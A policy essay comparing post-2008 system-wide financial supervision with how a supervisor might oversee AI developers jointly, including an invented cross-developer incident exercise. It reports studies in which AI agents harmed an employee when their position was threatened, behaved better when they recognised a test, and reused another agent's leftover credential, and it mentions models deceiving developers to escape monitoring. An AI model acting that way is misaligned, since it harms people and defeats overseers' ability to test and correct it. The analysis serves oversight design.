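Anthropic came closest to a Fed-style stress test in June 2025, when it put 16 models from several developers through the same scenarios. Each model worked as an email agent at a fictional company and faced a threat to its position or a conflict with its goal. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash took a seriously harmful action against an employee in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%.

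The rates show that models from rival companies, each tested by its own developer before release, could fail in the same way under the same pressure. They don't predict how often this would happen in an office, because Anthropic contrived the scenario to leave the model few other options, and the company said it knew of no such behavior in real use.

OpenAI and Anthropic went further that summer and tested each other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more questions and got more wrong. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated too readily with harmful requests, while o3 behaved about as well as Claude or better. Each company used its own tests and they hadn't agreed on a common scenario, so nobody could rank all the models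 on one scale. But the exchange showed that two competitors could give each other this kind of access and publish the results.

National AI institutes have run joint tests since 2024, but usually several institutes examine the same model. In July 2025 a group that included Singapore, Japan, Britain and Canada tested AI agents for fraud, data leaks and cyber risks in several languages. Much of what they learned was about testing methods, such as how much a change in settings could alter a score. Anyone comparing developers would need to know this first.

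The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 exercise put two developers' models in the same test. It showed that one company's model would use a credential left behind by another's agent, which separate tests could not have revealed. But without the number of runs per model, the results are of little use for comparing the developers.

Whereas all of these tested models, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency tested how people would respond to an AI security incident. In June 2024 it held a tabletop exercise with more than 50 specialists from government and industry, including staff from OpenAI and Microsoft, who discussed who would notify whom. The agency drew on that exercise and a later one to publish a voluntary guide to sharing information in January 2025. It didn't report how well any company had done.

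### An invented exercise: one update, four developers

These pieces could fit together in a single exercise. The one below is a construction, including all its numbers.

Four developers, A to D, use the same software to run safety evaluations. With the supplier's help, a government AI institute runs an exercise simulating an attacker who secretly alters an update that all four install at the same hour. The simulated attack is a harmless piece of code that alerts the institute whenever a real intruder could have read a password or key. A few people at each developer know about the exercise, but the security staff don't.

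Each developer supplies five things in advance:

- where the software runs and which accounts it can reach
- which safety tests depend on it and how long a replacement would take
- who has the authority to disconnect it at night or on a weekend
- whom the company would warn, and how
- how much customer traffic it handles, how much more it could take and which backup its customers use

The institute also sets the standards for failure. A developer fails if it takes more than 24 hours to notice the problem, more than 4 hours after that to warn the institute, or more than 12 hours after learning of the problem to disconnect the software. The sector fails if any developer is still exposed 24 hours after the first one notices the problem.

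In the first run, the developers aren't allowed to contact each other. A notices after 6 hours, B after 40 and C after 90, while D hasn't noticed when the exercise ends a week later. Once they know, A and B each need 2 hours to disconnect the software, C needs 6 and D would need 24.

Months later the institute repeats the exercise with a different hidden change, and this time it relays warnings within an hour. Suppose everyone works at the same speed as before. A again notices the change at hour 6, but its lawyers spend a day deciding what it may say, so it sends its warning at hour 30.

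| Hours until the software is disconnected | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | 8 | 42 | 96 | 168 (end of exercise) | 314 |
| A warns after 24 hours | 8 | 33 | 37 | 55 | 133 |
| If A had warned after 4 hours | 8 | 13 | 17 | 35 | 73 |

An examiner who saw only the first run would rate A the best of the four, because it found the problem and dealt with it quickly. But A's slow warning left the other three exposed for a combined 60 more hours, and none of A's own security figures would include that extra exposure. D would have missed the sector's deadline of hour 30 even with a prompt warning, because it took a day to act on one.

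The 2026 fault at Irregular gives a rough idea of how long detection and warning take in practice. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest incident, and the news took six more days to reach OpenAI. Nobody had agreed on deadlines, but both would have failed the standards here by a wide margin.

### When all four switch off

So far the exercise covers only the first shock. Second-round effects enter through the developers' own plans, as they did through firms' plans at the Bank of England.

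Suppose the altered software could reach keys that control the developers' public services. Each developer says it would suspend its services for a day while it changed the keys, and that customers could use a rival in the meantime. Each handles 100 units of traffic and has capacity for 120.

| Developers that suspend service | Traffic looking for a new home | Room at the others | Traffic left without service |
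|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| 3 | 300 | 20 | 280 |
| 4 | 400 | 0 | 400 |

If one developer suspends its service, 60% of its traffic can move to the other three. If all four suspend service, none of the traffic can move, and even a hospital with a careful backup plan loses both its main model and its backup. These plans fail together for much the same reason as the five banks' plans. The standard for fast action makes this worse, because a developer can meet it simply by turning everything off.

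Safety testing has a similar bottleneck. If all four developers name the same replacement testing company and it can take on only two new clients that month, the other two must delay their releases, release without the tests, or reconnect the suspect software early.

The institute would give these results to the developers and ask them to plan again. They might suspend only agents that can change other systems, take turns replacing their keys or arrange different testers. If the new plans still left 400 units without service, the institute would know that the developers can't solve the problem by planning separately.

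A poor result should have consequences, as it did in 2009. D could be given six months to speed up its response and repeat the exercise. Until then, it could be limited to running the evaluation software on machines with no route to its public services. A would need a warning it could send without a day of legal review. No single developer is at fault for the shared backup tester, so the institute would have to raise it with all four. For now, these measures would depend mostly on the developers agreeing to them.

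### Harm that happens before anyone notices

Mehta plans similar exercises, one of which also involves a compromised supplier. He would compare responses under his system with responses under present arrangements, as the exercise here compares runs with and without warnings, and use the results to revise his safety buffers and the agreed response plans. He doesn't describe a second round in which the developers' reactions change the scenario, although this would suit his interest in cascading failures better than timing alone.

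Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work in the Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity, give a reason to be cautious about exercises built around detection in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. In their models, a bad update or poisoned shared software is a common shock, and adding more agents that depend on the same thing doesn't dilute it. Monitoring can limit harm that people can stop or reverse, but not harm that is complete before anyone looks.

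In the invented exercise, an attacker might need one hour to copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. All four developers would then have lost their weights by the time A noticed at hour 6, and the outcome would be equally bad in every row of the first table. The institute should therefore record what an intruder could have taken by each hour, as well as when the developers reacted. If the worst loss came in the first hour, the developers would need to keep the software away from the weights or use different software, rather than rely on faster warnings.

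Nagaraj and Lee's result follows partly from their assumption that no review can stop the irreversible action in time. That may be false where a person must approve an action first. Their numbers are all illustrative, and they describe fitting the models to real data as the central open problem. A joint exercise could supply some of that data.

It could also provide evidence on contagion, which in their models has a threshold. In a simplified version, each compromised system passes the fault to $r$ others on average. If $r$ is below 1, one compromised system leads to an expected total of

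$$\frac{1}{1-r}$$

At $r=0.8$ the total is 5. If developers separate their systems well enough to halve $r$ to 0.4, the total falls to about 1.7. If $r$ is above 1, the fault can keep spreading until it has reached much of the network. The institute could estimate $r$ by counting how many customers' systems the harmless signal would have reached from each developer.

### Models that recognize a test

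One objection to testing AI models together is that they may behave better when they know they are being tested. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 took the harmful action in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said the situation was a test. The model's own statements determined how the runs were grouped, so its belief may not explain the whole gap.

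This especially distorts comparisons between developers. Suppose two developers' models both behave like this, but one recognizes the test in 20% of runs and the other in 80%. The first would show a harmful rate of about 45% and the second about 16%. The second would look almost three times as safe only because it recognized the test more often. If all the models recognized the test equally often, the comparison would be fair, but every result would still understate the harmful rate.

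Models also make the opposite mistake, as Mythos 5 did in the Irregular incidents when it mistook the real internet for part of a test. More realistic exercises may teach testers more about a model, but a model that has seen many of them has more reason to mistake the real world for another exercise.

Testers can reduce the problem by basing scenarios on ordinary work, reading the model's reasoning where they have access to it, and reporting how often each model appeared to recognize the test. The invented exercise avoids much of the problem because the institute is mainly timing people and procedures. People also behave differently in drills, so the security staff aren't told the date. But the problem fully applies where a developer uses an AI agent to watch for intruders, because the agent may recognize the test and behave differently.

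### Preparing for the exam

Developers might also prepare for the scenario without becoming safer, as some banks have. Barr describes how, in the late 2010s, some banks began buying "macro hedges", short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the stress test. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and buying them cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, the hedges would have become too expensive to renew, so the protection would have run out when the banks needed it.

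This is one of Barr's reasons for opposing the new disclosure rules, which he compares to handing out exam questions in advance. He expects banks to crowd into assets whose risks the published models understate, which would make the test itself a source of common exposure. He also fears that models will stop changing if every revision needs public comment. Supervisors' tests of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac became formulaic in this way before 2008 and failed to detect the growing risk.

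Banks, however, fairly complain that a secret model decides how much capital they must hold. In response to the worry about gaming, a supervisor quoted by GARP (2026) says examiners can watch for changes in a bank's portfolio and act on them. Supervisors eventually dealt with the macro hedges this way, but only after banks had used them.

Preparation is less of a worry in the AI exercise if it leaves the developer safer afterwards against many attacks, as listing its keys, separating its systems and rehearsing a warning do. Telling staff to watch one supplier in the week of the exercise gives no such lasting protection. To discourage this, the institute could publish the standards and the general type of scenario, keep the supplier and the date secret, and change the route of attack each time.

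Barr proposes separating the test from the capital requirement, so that supervisors can change scenarios freely and banks gain less by gaming them. An AI version could start the same way, requiring developers to fix what the exercise uncovers but tying no penalty to their scores. That would put less pressure on a developer like D, but a heavy penalty would give developers more reason to hide their weaknesses from the institute.

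### What to publish

A joint exercise would produce a list of every leading developer's accounts, suppliers and weak points, which would be valuable to an attacker. It could also reveal commercial secrets, such as how much spare computing capacity a rival has.

The two kinds of bank test handle secrecy differently. In 2009 American supervisors published each bank's result, because investors needed to know which banks were sound and the government was ready to support the rest. The Bank of England said its exercise was not a test of individual firms and that it would publish nothing about any of them. The British approach suits a first AI exercise better, because publishing D's 24-hour delay before D had fixed it would help attackers, and there would be no similar support to limit the damage.

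The institute could publish the sector's results, such as the 133 hours of exposure and the 400 units of traffic left without service, and add each developer's times once that developer had passed a repeat test. Anonymity wouldn't last long among four companies, since B, C and D would know who had warned them late. Developers could keep their most sensitive records on site, where the institute's staff would inspect them and take away only the times and totals. Outsiders would then have to trust the institute, and the institute would have less material for comparing weaknesses from year to year.

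## Has system-wide supervision worked in finance?

These tests, the council and the data office have had a mixed record since 2010, and it's debatable whether the United States ever fully adopted system-wide supervision.

### Bigger versions of the old tools

Kress and Zhang, two law professors who used to work at the Federal Reserve, argue that system-wide supervision mostly didn't work in finance. They sort the post-crisis reforms by what each one does and conclude that most are "supersized" versions of the older firm-by-firm rules. They admit that they also called these reforms macroprudential in earlier work.

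Kress and Zhang's main example is stress tests, because the Fed uses them chiefly to set each bank's own capital. In 2022, 12 of the 23 US banks tested received the minimum buffer of 2.5%, the same as smaller banks that didn't take the test. Research they cite also finds that the largest banks have become more alike since the tests began, so banks may already have started crowding into favored assets, as Barr fears.

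Another example is the rule that a bank must hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The rule protects the bank, but in a panic the bank may hoard cash to look strong, leaving firms that normally borrow from it short of cash.

The rule for the most connected banks comes closer to a system-wide approach. But when the Fed set the extra capital these banks must hold, it assumed that a bank with twice the systemic-importance score would do twice the damage if it failed. The Fed thought the damage probably rose faster than that, so the extra requirement was too low. The Fed has also had a counter-cyclical buffer since 2013, but had never raised it above zero when Kress and Zhang wrote, despite a very long expansion. Raising the buffer slows lending now, while the benefit is a milder crisis at some unknown date.

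Two reforms meet Kress and Zhang's standard. One bars each of the most important American banks from having more than 15% of its core capital at risk with another bank in that group. The other requires firms to trade many derivatives through a clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller and spreads losses among its members. About 78% of interest rate swaps went through a clearing house in 2021, compared with 15% of swaps in 2007. Some scholars warn that this shift concentrates risk in the clearing houses.

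Kress and Zhang want Congress to create a single financial stability regulator, as Britain and Australia have. Failing that, they want the existing agencies to strengthen the counter-cyclical rules, fix the liquidity rules, account for banks' reactions to one another in stress tests, watch for correlated exposures and extend central clearing. Kress and Zhang would also keep the firm-by-firm rules.

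### What extra equity can do

Daniel Tarullo, who helped design the stress tests as a Fed governor, had defended them a decade earlier. He argued that testing all the banks at once lets supervisors see the exposures they share. He also called the extra capital for the most important banks "clearly macroprudential", because its main purpose is to prevent a collapse of the whole system.

A simpler defense is that the label doesn't matter if the tool works. Suppose the five banks that held the same bond had each started with 10 of equity and 90 of debt, instead of 5 and 95. The bond again loses 2%, and every 100 of sales again lowers its price by 1%.

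| | Equity of 5, must return to 5% | Equity of 10, must return to 10% | Equity of 10, may fall to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds each bank sells | 38 | 18 | 0 |
| Fall in price when all five sell | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Further loss to each bank | 1.14 | 0.72 | 0 |

Doubling each bank's equity is an ordinary microprudential step, yet it halves the forced selling even under a rigid rule. If banks are allowed to run down the extra equity, the selling stops altogether. Kress and Zhang report that regulators more than tripled the equity that banks generally have to hold, from about 2% of risk-weighted assets to 7%. So even if Kress and Zhang have classified the reforms correctly, the reforms may still have made the system much safer. But the results in the last column of the table depend on banks using their reserves in a crisis, which they didn't always do in 2020.

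### March 2020

When the pandemic spread in March 2020, investors rushed to sell US Treasury bonds, usually among the easiest assets to sell. Large banks normally buy when sellers outnumber buyers, but this time they held back. A leverage rule required the most important banks to hold capital worth 5% of their assets, however safe the assets, so buying another $100 billion of Treasuries would have required $5 billion more capital.

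Regulators also urged banks to draw on their liquid reserves, even if this temporarily took them below the required level. Banks instead added to their reserves and cut back their trading. Kress and Zhang cite a Bank of England official, Victoria Saporta, who saw signs that banks had been too reluctant to use their reserves. The Fed ended the turmoil by buying more than $1 trillion of Treasuries in about a month. It also temporarily exempted Treasuries from the leverage rule.

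Money market funds are prone to runs because they invest in short-term debt and many savers treat them like bank accounts. FSOC saw this weakness before the pandemic exposed it, and after 2008 it pressed the SEC to regulate the funds more strictly. According to Kress and Zhang, this was the only time FSOC had used its power to recommend rules for a financial activity. The SEC adopted much weaker reforms than FSOC wanted. In March 2020 investors ran from some of these funds again, and the Fed had to rescue them.

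FSOC was less prepared for the trouble in the Treasury market. Hedge funds had borrowed heavily to buy Treasuries, partly through repo lending that OFR could not yet monitor. The council's working group on hedge funds had also lapsed, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen revived it only in 2021. The banks stayed solvent, which suggests the extra equity helped, but the Fed stepped in so quickly that it's hard to know how they would have done without its help.

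### Pension funds in 2022

Britain already had much of what Kress and Zhang recommend. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee watches the whole financial system and has legal powers over banks. It has also used its counter-cyclical buffer, cutting it from 1% to zero in March 2020 and raising it to 2% by July 2023.

In September 2022 Britain faced a financial crisis outside the banks. Many British pension funds had borrowed against government bonds through vehicles called liability-driven investment (LDI) funds. On 23 September the government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, and bond prices fell sharply. Lenders demanded more collateral from the LDI funds, which sold government bonds to raise it, pushing prices down further. The Bank of England began buying bonds on 28 September and bought about £19 billion of them over 13 working days.

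The committee had examined this kind of risk in 2018, including whether pension funds could meet calls for collateral if interest rates jumped. It had not prepared for a jump as large as the one in 2022, when yields on 30-year government bonds rose more than twice as much in four days as in any other four-day period since 2000.

The committee also had little direct control over LDI funds. The Pensions Regulator supervised pension schemes, and many of the funds were based in Ireland or Luxembourg. The committee could make recommendations, and in March 2023 it called for LDI funds to be able to survive a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points. A single body with a clear mandate didn't solve the problem, because the borrowing had moved to firms it didn't regulate.

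### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had bought long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value as rates rose. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, and many belonged to technology start-ups that shared investors. After the bank announced a loss and a plan to raise money, customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023. Regulators closed the bank the next morning.

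Many banks had similar losses. On 6 March the head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation said in a speech that American banks had about $620 billion of unrealized losses on their securities. Few people expected customers to leave so fast, but supervisors had already measured the common exposure.

Kress and Zhang note that regulators in the first Trump administration had also weakened requirements, particularly for banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion. The Fed had not yet put the bank through its stress test, and the 2022 scenario assumed falling interest rates, so it would have missed the danger from rising rates anyway. In April 2023, a review led by Michael Barr found that Fed supervisors had noticed many of the bank's weaknesses but hadn't forced it to fix them quickly enough.

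Silicon Valley Bank's collapse was partly a failure of ordinary supervision, since a tougher examiner might have saved it without knowing anything about other banks. But the panic spread to banks with similar customers or losses, and to stop it the government guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank.

| Crisis | What system-wide supervisors knew | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
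| US markets, March 2020 | Money market funds were prone to runs | Power over the funds, and data on hedge funds |
| British pension funds, 2022 | LDI funds could face calls for collateral | Power over the funds, and a severe enough scenario |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Banks had large losses on bonds | The will to act early |

Some Fed officials are still unsure how much warning they would get of trouble in the financial system. The Business Times' *Federal Reserve policymakers concerned about financial system risks, minutes show* reports that staff described the system as resilient at the October 2026 meeting. Some officials worried that weaknesses at banks "could emerge rapidly even after seemingly reassuring initial assessments", and that the Fed's data might miss some exposures. A few discussed a dedicated program of asset purchases for the next time markets stop functioning properly.

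### Four designations

The money market funds showed how little FSOC's recommendations could achieve. FSOC has a stronger power under the Dodd-Frank Act. It can designate a nonbank financial company if the company's distress, or the nature of its business, could threaten American financial stability. At least two-thirds of the voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, must agree. A designated company must meet the Federal Reserve's requirements for capital, liquidity and risk management.

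FSOC has used this power on four companies.

| Company | Designated | Released | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote, after it shrank |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

GE Capital is the best evidence that designation can change a company. It sold more than half its assets and relied less on short-term borrowing, and FSOC concluded that its failure would no longer threaten the financial system. Its parent also had commercial reasons to leave finance, so designation was probably only part of the reason for these changes.

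MetLife, an insurer, sued instead. Judge Rosemary Collyer found that FSOC's own guidance required it to consider how likely a company was to get into trouble, and that FSOC had skipped this step for MetLife without acknowledging the change. She also faulted FSOC for ignoring what designation would cost the company. The government dropped its appeal in January 2018.

Since then the rules have changed with each administration. FSOC had issued its first guidance in 2012 and added procedures in 2015, according to the Federal Register (2023). In 2019, under President Trump, FSOC promised to designate a company only if addressing the activity that caused the risk wouldn't be enough and the expected benefits justified the costs. New guidance in 2023, under President Biden, dropped both conditions. In March 2026 FSOC proposed to bring them back, and Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) calls the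 proposal largely a return to the 2019 approach.

There is a fair argument for starting with activities. If FSOC designates one company, its rivals can keep selling the same products without the extra costs, a concern Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) mention in their history of the guidance. A rule for the activity would cover every company that engages in it. But FSOC can only recommend such a rule, so starting with activities means FSOC relies first on its weaker power.

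The result of the cost-benefit test can depend on a company's chance of failure, which nobody knows. Suppose that a company's failure would cost the economy $500 billion, and that designation would halve the chance of failure at a cost of $1 billion a year. If the company has a 1% chance of failing each year, designation is worth $2.5 billion a year and passes the test. If the chance is 0.2%, designation is worth only $0.5 billion a year and fails. Nobody can tell from a single company's record which of these chances is correct.

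The 2026 proposal also includes an "off-ramp", according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations*. FSOC would tell a company or its regulators how to reduce the risk and give them time to do it before any designation. This might produce changes like GE Capital's without years of litigation. It would work only if companies believed that FSOC might designate them, and the rest of the proposal makes that less likely. The fund industry's trade body, ICI, welcomed the plan in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026) and urged the Senate to pass a related bill.

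The council does not appear to have finalized the proposal by early December 2026. It was still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). The account of the next meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), mentions votes on a $9.3 million budget and the minutes, but none on the guidance.

Under either approach, FSOC has designated no company in over a decade, as American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* points out. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by the inspectors general who oversee FSOC, found that the council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required a meeting every quarter. FSOC explained that the committee had not met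 because it had selected no company for designation.

The inspectors accepted this because other committees were monitoring risks, and they suggested changing the charter to require meetings only when a company was under review. They reached no conclusion on whether the 2023 guidance was good enough, since FSOC was about to replace it. An unused power can still deter companies from taking risks, but this one probably deters them less each year.

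### Stability as growth

The Financial Stability Oversight Council has also changed what it means by financial stability. In a letter introducing its 2025 annual report, Bessent notes that the Dodd-Frank Act never defined the term. Officials had usually treated stability as a matter of finding weaknesses that could interrupt lending, payments or other critical services. Bessent considers this important but insufficient, because he thinks stability also depends on economic growth and economic security.

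He reasons that when incomes rise, debts become easier to repay and tax revenue strengthens the government's finances. Regulators usually weigh the cost of each new rule separately and rarely consider the combined burden. He therefore wants FSOC to look for rules that hold back growth. A new group on market resilience will look for weaknesses in the markets for Treasuries, short-term funding, shares and credit, and examine whether regulation imposes undue costs on them. Another group will watch household finances for early signs of stress. He defines economic security as secure domestic production and reliable access to global resources, and he wants financial rules to encourage lending to strategic sectors.

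He is right that growth makes debts easier to bear and that rules can combine to do harm. But growth is strongest in a boom, which is when Crockett thought the usual indicators were most misleading. A council that counts growth as stability has less reason to restrain lending then. It may also struggle to warn about a strategic sector if its own policy is to direct more credit there.

### Do the tools prevent crises?

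Statistical evidence from many countries is more encouraging about particular tools than about councils. *Effects of Macroprudential Policy* (2020), by Araujo, Patnam and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund, combined more than 6,000 estimates from 58 studies. On average, tighter rules reduced credit, though the effect varied a lot between tools. The effect on house prices was weaker and less certain. Some borrowing moved to lenders outside the rules, and economic activity slowed in the short run.

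One of the most common tools abroad is a limit on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house. At a limit of 80%, the buyer of a $300,000 house can borrow at most $240,000. *The Costs of Macroprudential Policy* (Richter, Schularick and Shim, 2019) found that tighter limits substantially slowed the growth of credit and house prices. Cutting the limit by 10 percentage points was also associated with 1.1% lower output over four years, but that estimate was imprecise and the effect appeared only in emerging economies.

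American regulators have no authority to set such a limit for all mortgages, as Kress and Zhang point out. After the crisis they instead required lenders to check that borrowers could repay, and required firms that package mortgages into securities to keep at least 5% of the risk. Ryan Bubb and Prasad Krishnamurthy, whom Kress and Zhang cite, object that lenders in a bubble expect house prices to keep rising and so see little risk in lending too much. The rules therefore do least when the danger is greatest, whereas a fixed limit on borrowing doesn't depend on lenders' expectations.

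Some evidence also supports building up reserves in good times. In 2000, Spain began requiring its banks to set aside extra money for future losses. Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues compared Spanish banks and found that one more percentage point of buffer raised lending to companies by about 9 percentage points during the slump. The policy cushioned the crisis, but Spain still had a housing crash, and its banks needed European rescue money in 2012.

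It is much harder to show that any tool has prevented a crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann give a rate of one crisis in 43 years for a typical OECD country. At that rate, a country with no macroprudential tools has about a 79% chance of getting through a decade without a crisis, so a calm decade in the United States is weak evidence that its tools work.

Studying more countries helps only to a limited extent. Forty countries over ten years would have about nine crises at that rate. If the tools halved the rate, researchers might count five. But even if the tools did nothing, there would be about a one in ten chance of seeing five or fewer, assuming crises strike each country independently. Crises tend to arrive together, as in 2008, which makes the evidence weaker still. Governments also tend to tighten rules when credit is booming, so tight rules would come just before many crises, and a simple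 comparison might wrongly suggest that the rules caused them.

### What AI supervisors would inherit

The best evidence supports fairly simple rules, such as limits on borrowing and larger reserves, which work without anyone having to predict a crisis. An AI supervisor could set similar rules for isolating powerful agents or testing them before use. A cap on how much a developer relies on one supplier, like the American limit on banks' exposure to one another, would be of limited use because developers could still share a supplier. If the cap were half, four developers could each get half their safety testing from the same company, and one fault there could affect all four. The supervisor would have to compare the developers' choices to detect this.

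Some of the failures in finance came from features of banking. Banks hoarded cash in 2020, which made it unavailable to their customers. A developer that keeps its agents isolated during an emergency doesn't make a rival's agents less isolated. Some AI precautions could still run short, like the replacement testers in the invented exercise, but most are less likely than bank reserves to make a crisis worse when everyone holds on to them.

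Other failures would probably recur. The Fed never raised its counter-cyclical buffer because restraint in a boom has an immediate downside and an invisible benefit. An official deciding whether to slow down AI developers during a surge in capabilities would face the same choice, with investors and national security officials opposed to any delay. Britain's use of its buffer shows that this reluctance isn't inevitable. Mehta's coordinator would have the same kind of discretion that allowed American officials to leave the bank buffer at zero, though it would have to explain its decisions publicly. A rule that tightened automatically unless the coordinator publicly suspended it would put the burden on those who wanted to relax it.

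Activity would also move to where the rules were weakest, as it did with the LDI funds. AI companies could train or run a model in another country, and users could switch to downloadable models. A coordinator with authority over only the largest domestic developers might miss risk building up elsewhere.

Designating an AI developer would be harder to defend in court than designating MetLife was. FSOC had decades of data on failed insurers and banks, but nobody has a comparable record for estimating how likely a frontier developer is to fail catastrophically. If a law required that estimate before designation, as FSOC's 2026 proposal would for nonbanks, the supervisor might never be able to designate anyone. The law could instead base designation on facts the supervisor can check, such as how many hospitals or power companies depend on a developer's models and how long they would need to replace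 them.

The law would also need to define the supervisor's purpose. Congress left "financial stability" undefined, so Bessent could, without new legislation, widen its meaning to include economic growth. A future government could decide that AI safety depends mainly on staying ahead of China and tell the supervisor to look for rules that slow developers down. A statute that named the harms to prevent, such as one flaw disabling several developers' models at once, would make such reinterpretation harder, though officials could still choose not to use their powers.

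## Who has the information and the legal power to supervise the whole AI sector?

Nobody supervises AI developers as a group, but several public bodies already receive information from more than one of them. A supervisor for the whole sector would need to be able to do five things:

1. compel every leading developer to supply comparable data
2. combine confidential reports from different developers
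3. share what it learns with other authorities
4. require developers to take part in a joint exercise
5. act on what it finds, even if no single developer has broken a rule

FSOC, OFR and the Federal Reserve can together do most of this for American finance. No AI body comes close to all five.

| Body | Compel data | Combine reports | Share findings | Require a joint exercise | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
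| European Commission | Yes, to check each provider's compliance | Yes, but has no duty to | With national authorities | No express power | Fine a provider, or restrict or recall a model |
| California | Incident reports and risk summaries | Yes, in a yearly summary | With state and federal government | No | Sue for fines |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Only through its members' agencies | If developers report | Within government | No | Only through its members' agencies |
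| CAISI (US) | No | Its own test results | Within government | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Its own test results | By agreement | No | No |

### What Brussels can demand

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk", in the Act's sense of large-scale harm, if training it took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, and the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

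Providers of these models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Those that follow the Act's code of practice promise a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and order a provider to reduce a risk or take the model off the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

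None of these duties concerns the risk that several providers pose together. Each provider assesses its own models, and the Commission can ask for extra information mainly to judge whether that provider complies with the Act. The Commission could probably ask a provider about cloud providers and testing companies, since a provider has to identify the sources of risk from its model and protect the model from theft. It would find it much harder to justify ordering a provider to join four rivals in a drill.

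The AI Office could still compare the reports it receives. If five providers reported the same jailbreak in one month, one official could read all five reports and the office could evaluate each model. But the Act defines a serious incident mainly by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice adds serious security breaches. Providers might never report a jailbreak that worked on every model if nobody had yet used it to do harm.

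### What the states collect

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and the office will send the governor and legislature an anonymized summary each year, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

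The office also receives a summary of each large developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries may be the most useful information any American authority collects for a system-wide view, because Mehta wants to begin with internal systems. But they may be hard to compare, because each developer chooses its own method and can set a different reasonable schedule.

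The public can't obtain the incident reports through records requests, and even state lawmakers may receive versions without the details that companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). If four developers each reported a fault at the same testing company and treated the company's name as a trade secret, a lawmaker would see four apparently unrelated incidents. The office's own staff could see the connection, but the law doesn't require them to look for one.

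The law also defines incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without either. The Irregular break-ins hurt nobody, so they probably didn't qualify. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom presented an 85-page plan that would extend disclosure to losses of control like the Hugging Face breach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).

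*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California should carry out SB 53, describes the law as a way of producing evidence for later policy. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. The study says California still needs to ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents, and lists how to sort incident reports among the early choices that will shape the system for years. If the office sorts reports only by severity, it could miss four minor incidents with the same cause. One of the study's writers has since joined that office and another has joined Anthropic, so its advice comes from people close to both the government and the industry.

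*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The department's staff already handle confidential reports from banks and insurers. Anthropic found the Irregular fault on 23 July, told Irregular on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. If the fault had counted as a reportable incident, Anthropic would have had until about 26 July to report it under New York's deadline and 7 August under California's. New York's deadline could therefore have brought in a regulator before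 Irregular knew, while California's would have added nothing because it fell after the public disclosure.

Illinois's SB 315 follows a similar model but adds safety audits, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) singles out among the new state laws. An audit provides some of the verification that ARI finds missing in California, but each audit covers only one developer. The three states could compare what they receive. California can accept reports made under a federal standard instead of its own, which would spare companies some duplicate reporting but could leave the state with less information if the federal reports stayed secret.

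### An accord and a task force

Washington has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. Crowell & Moring describe four layers of control that each company agreed to adopt:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use
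- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives the results

Each of the four layers covers a single company. If six auditors report to six boards, none of them can see a weakness that the companies share. A single auditor working for all six might notice it, but confidentiality agreements could stop it from warning anyone, and the auditor would become a common exposure, as Irregular did.

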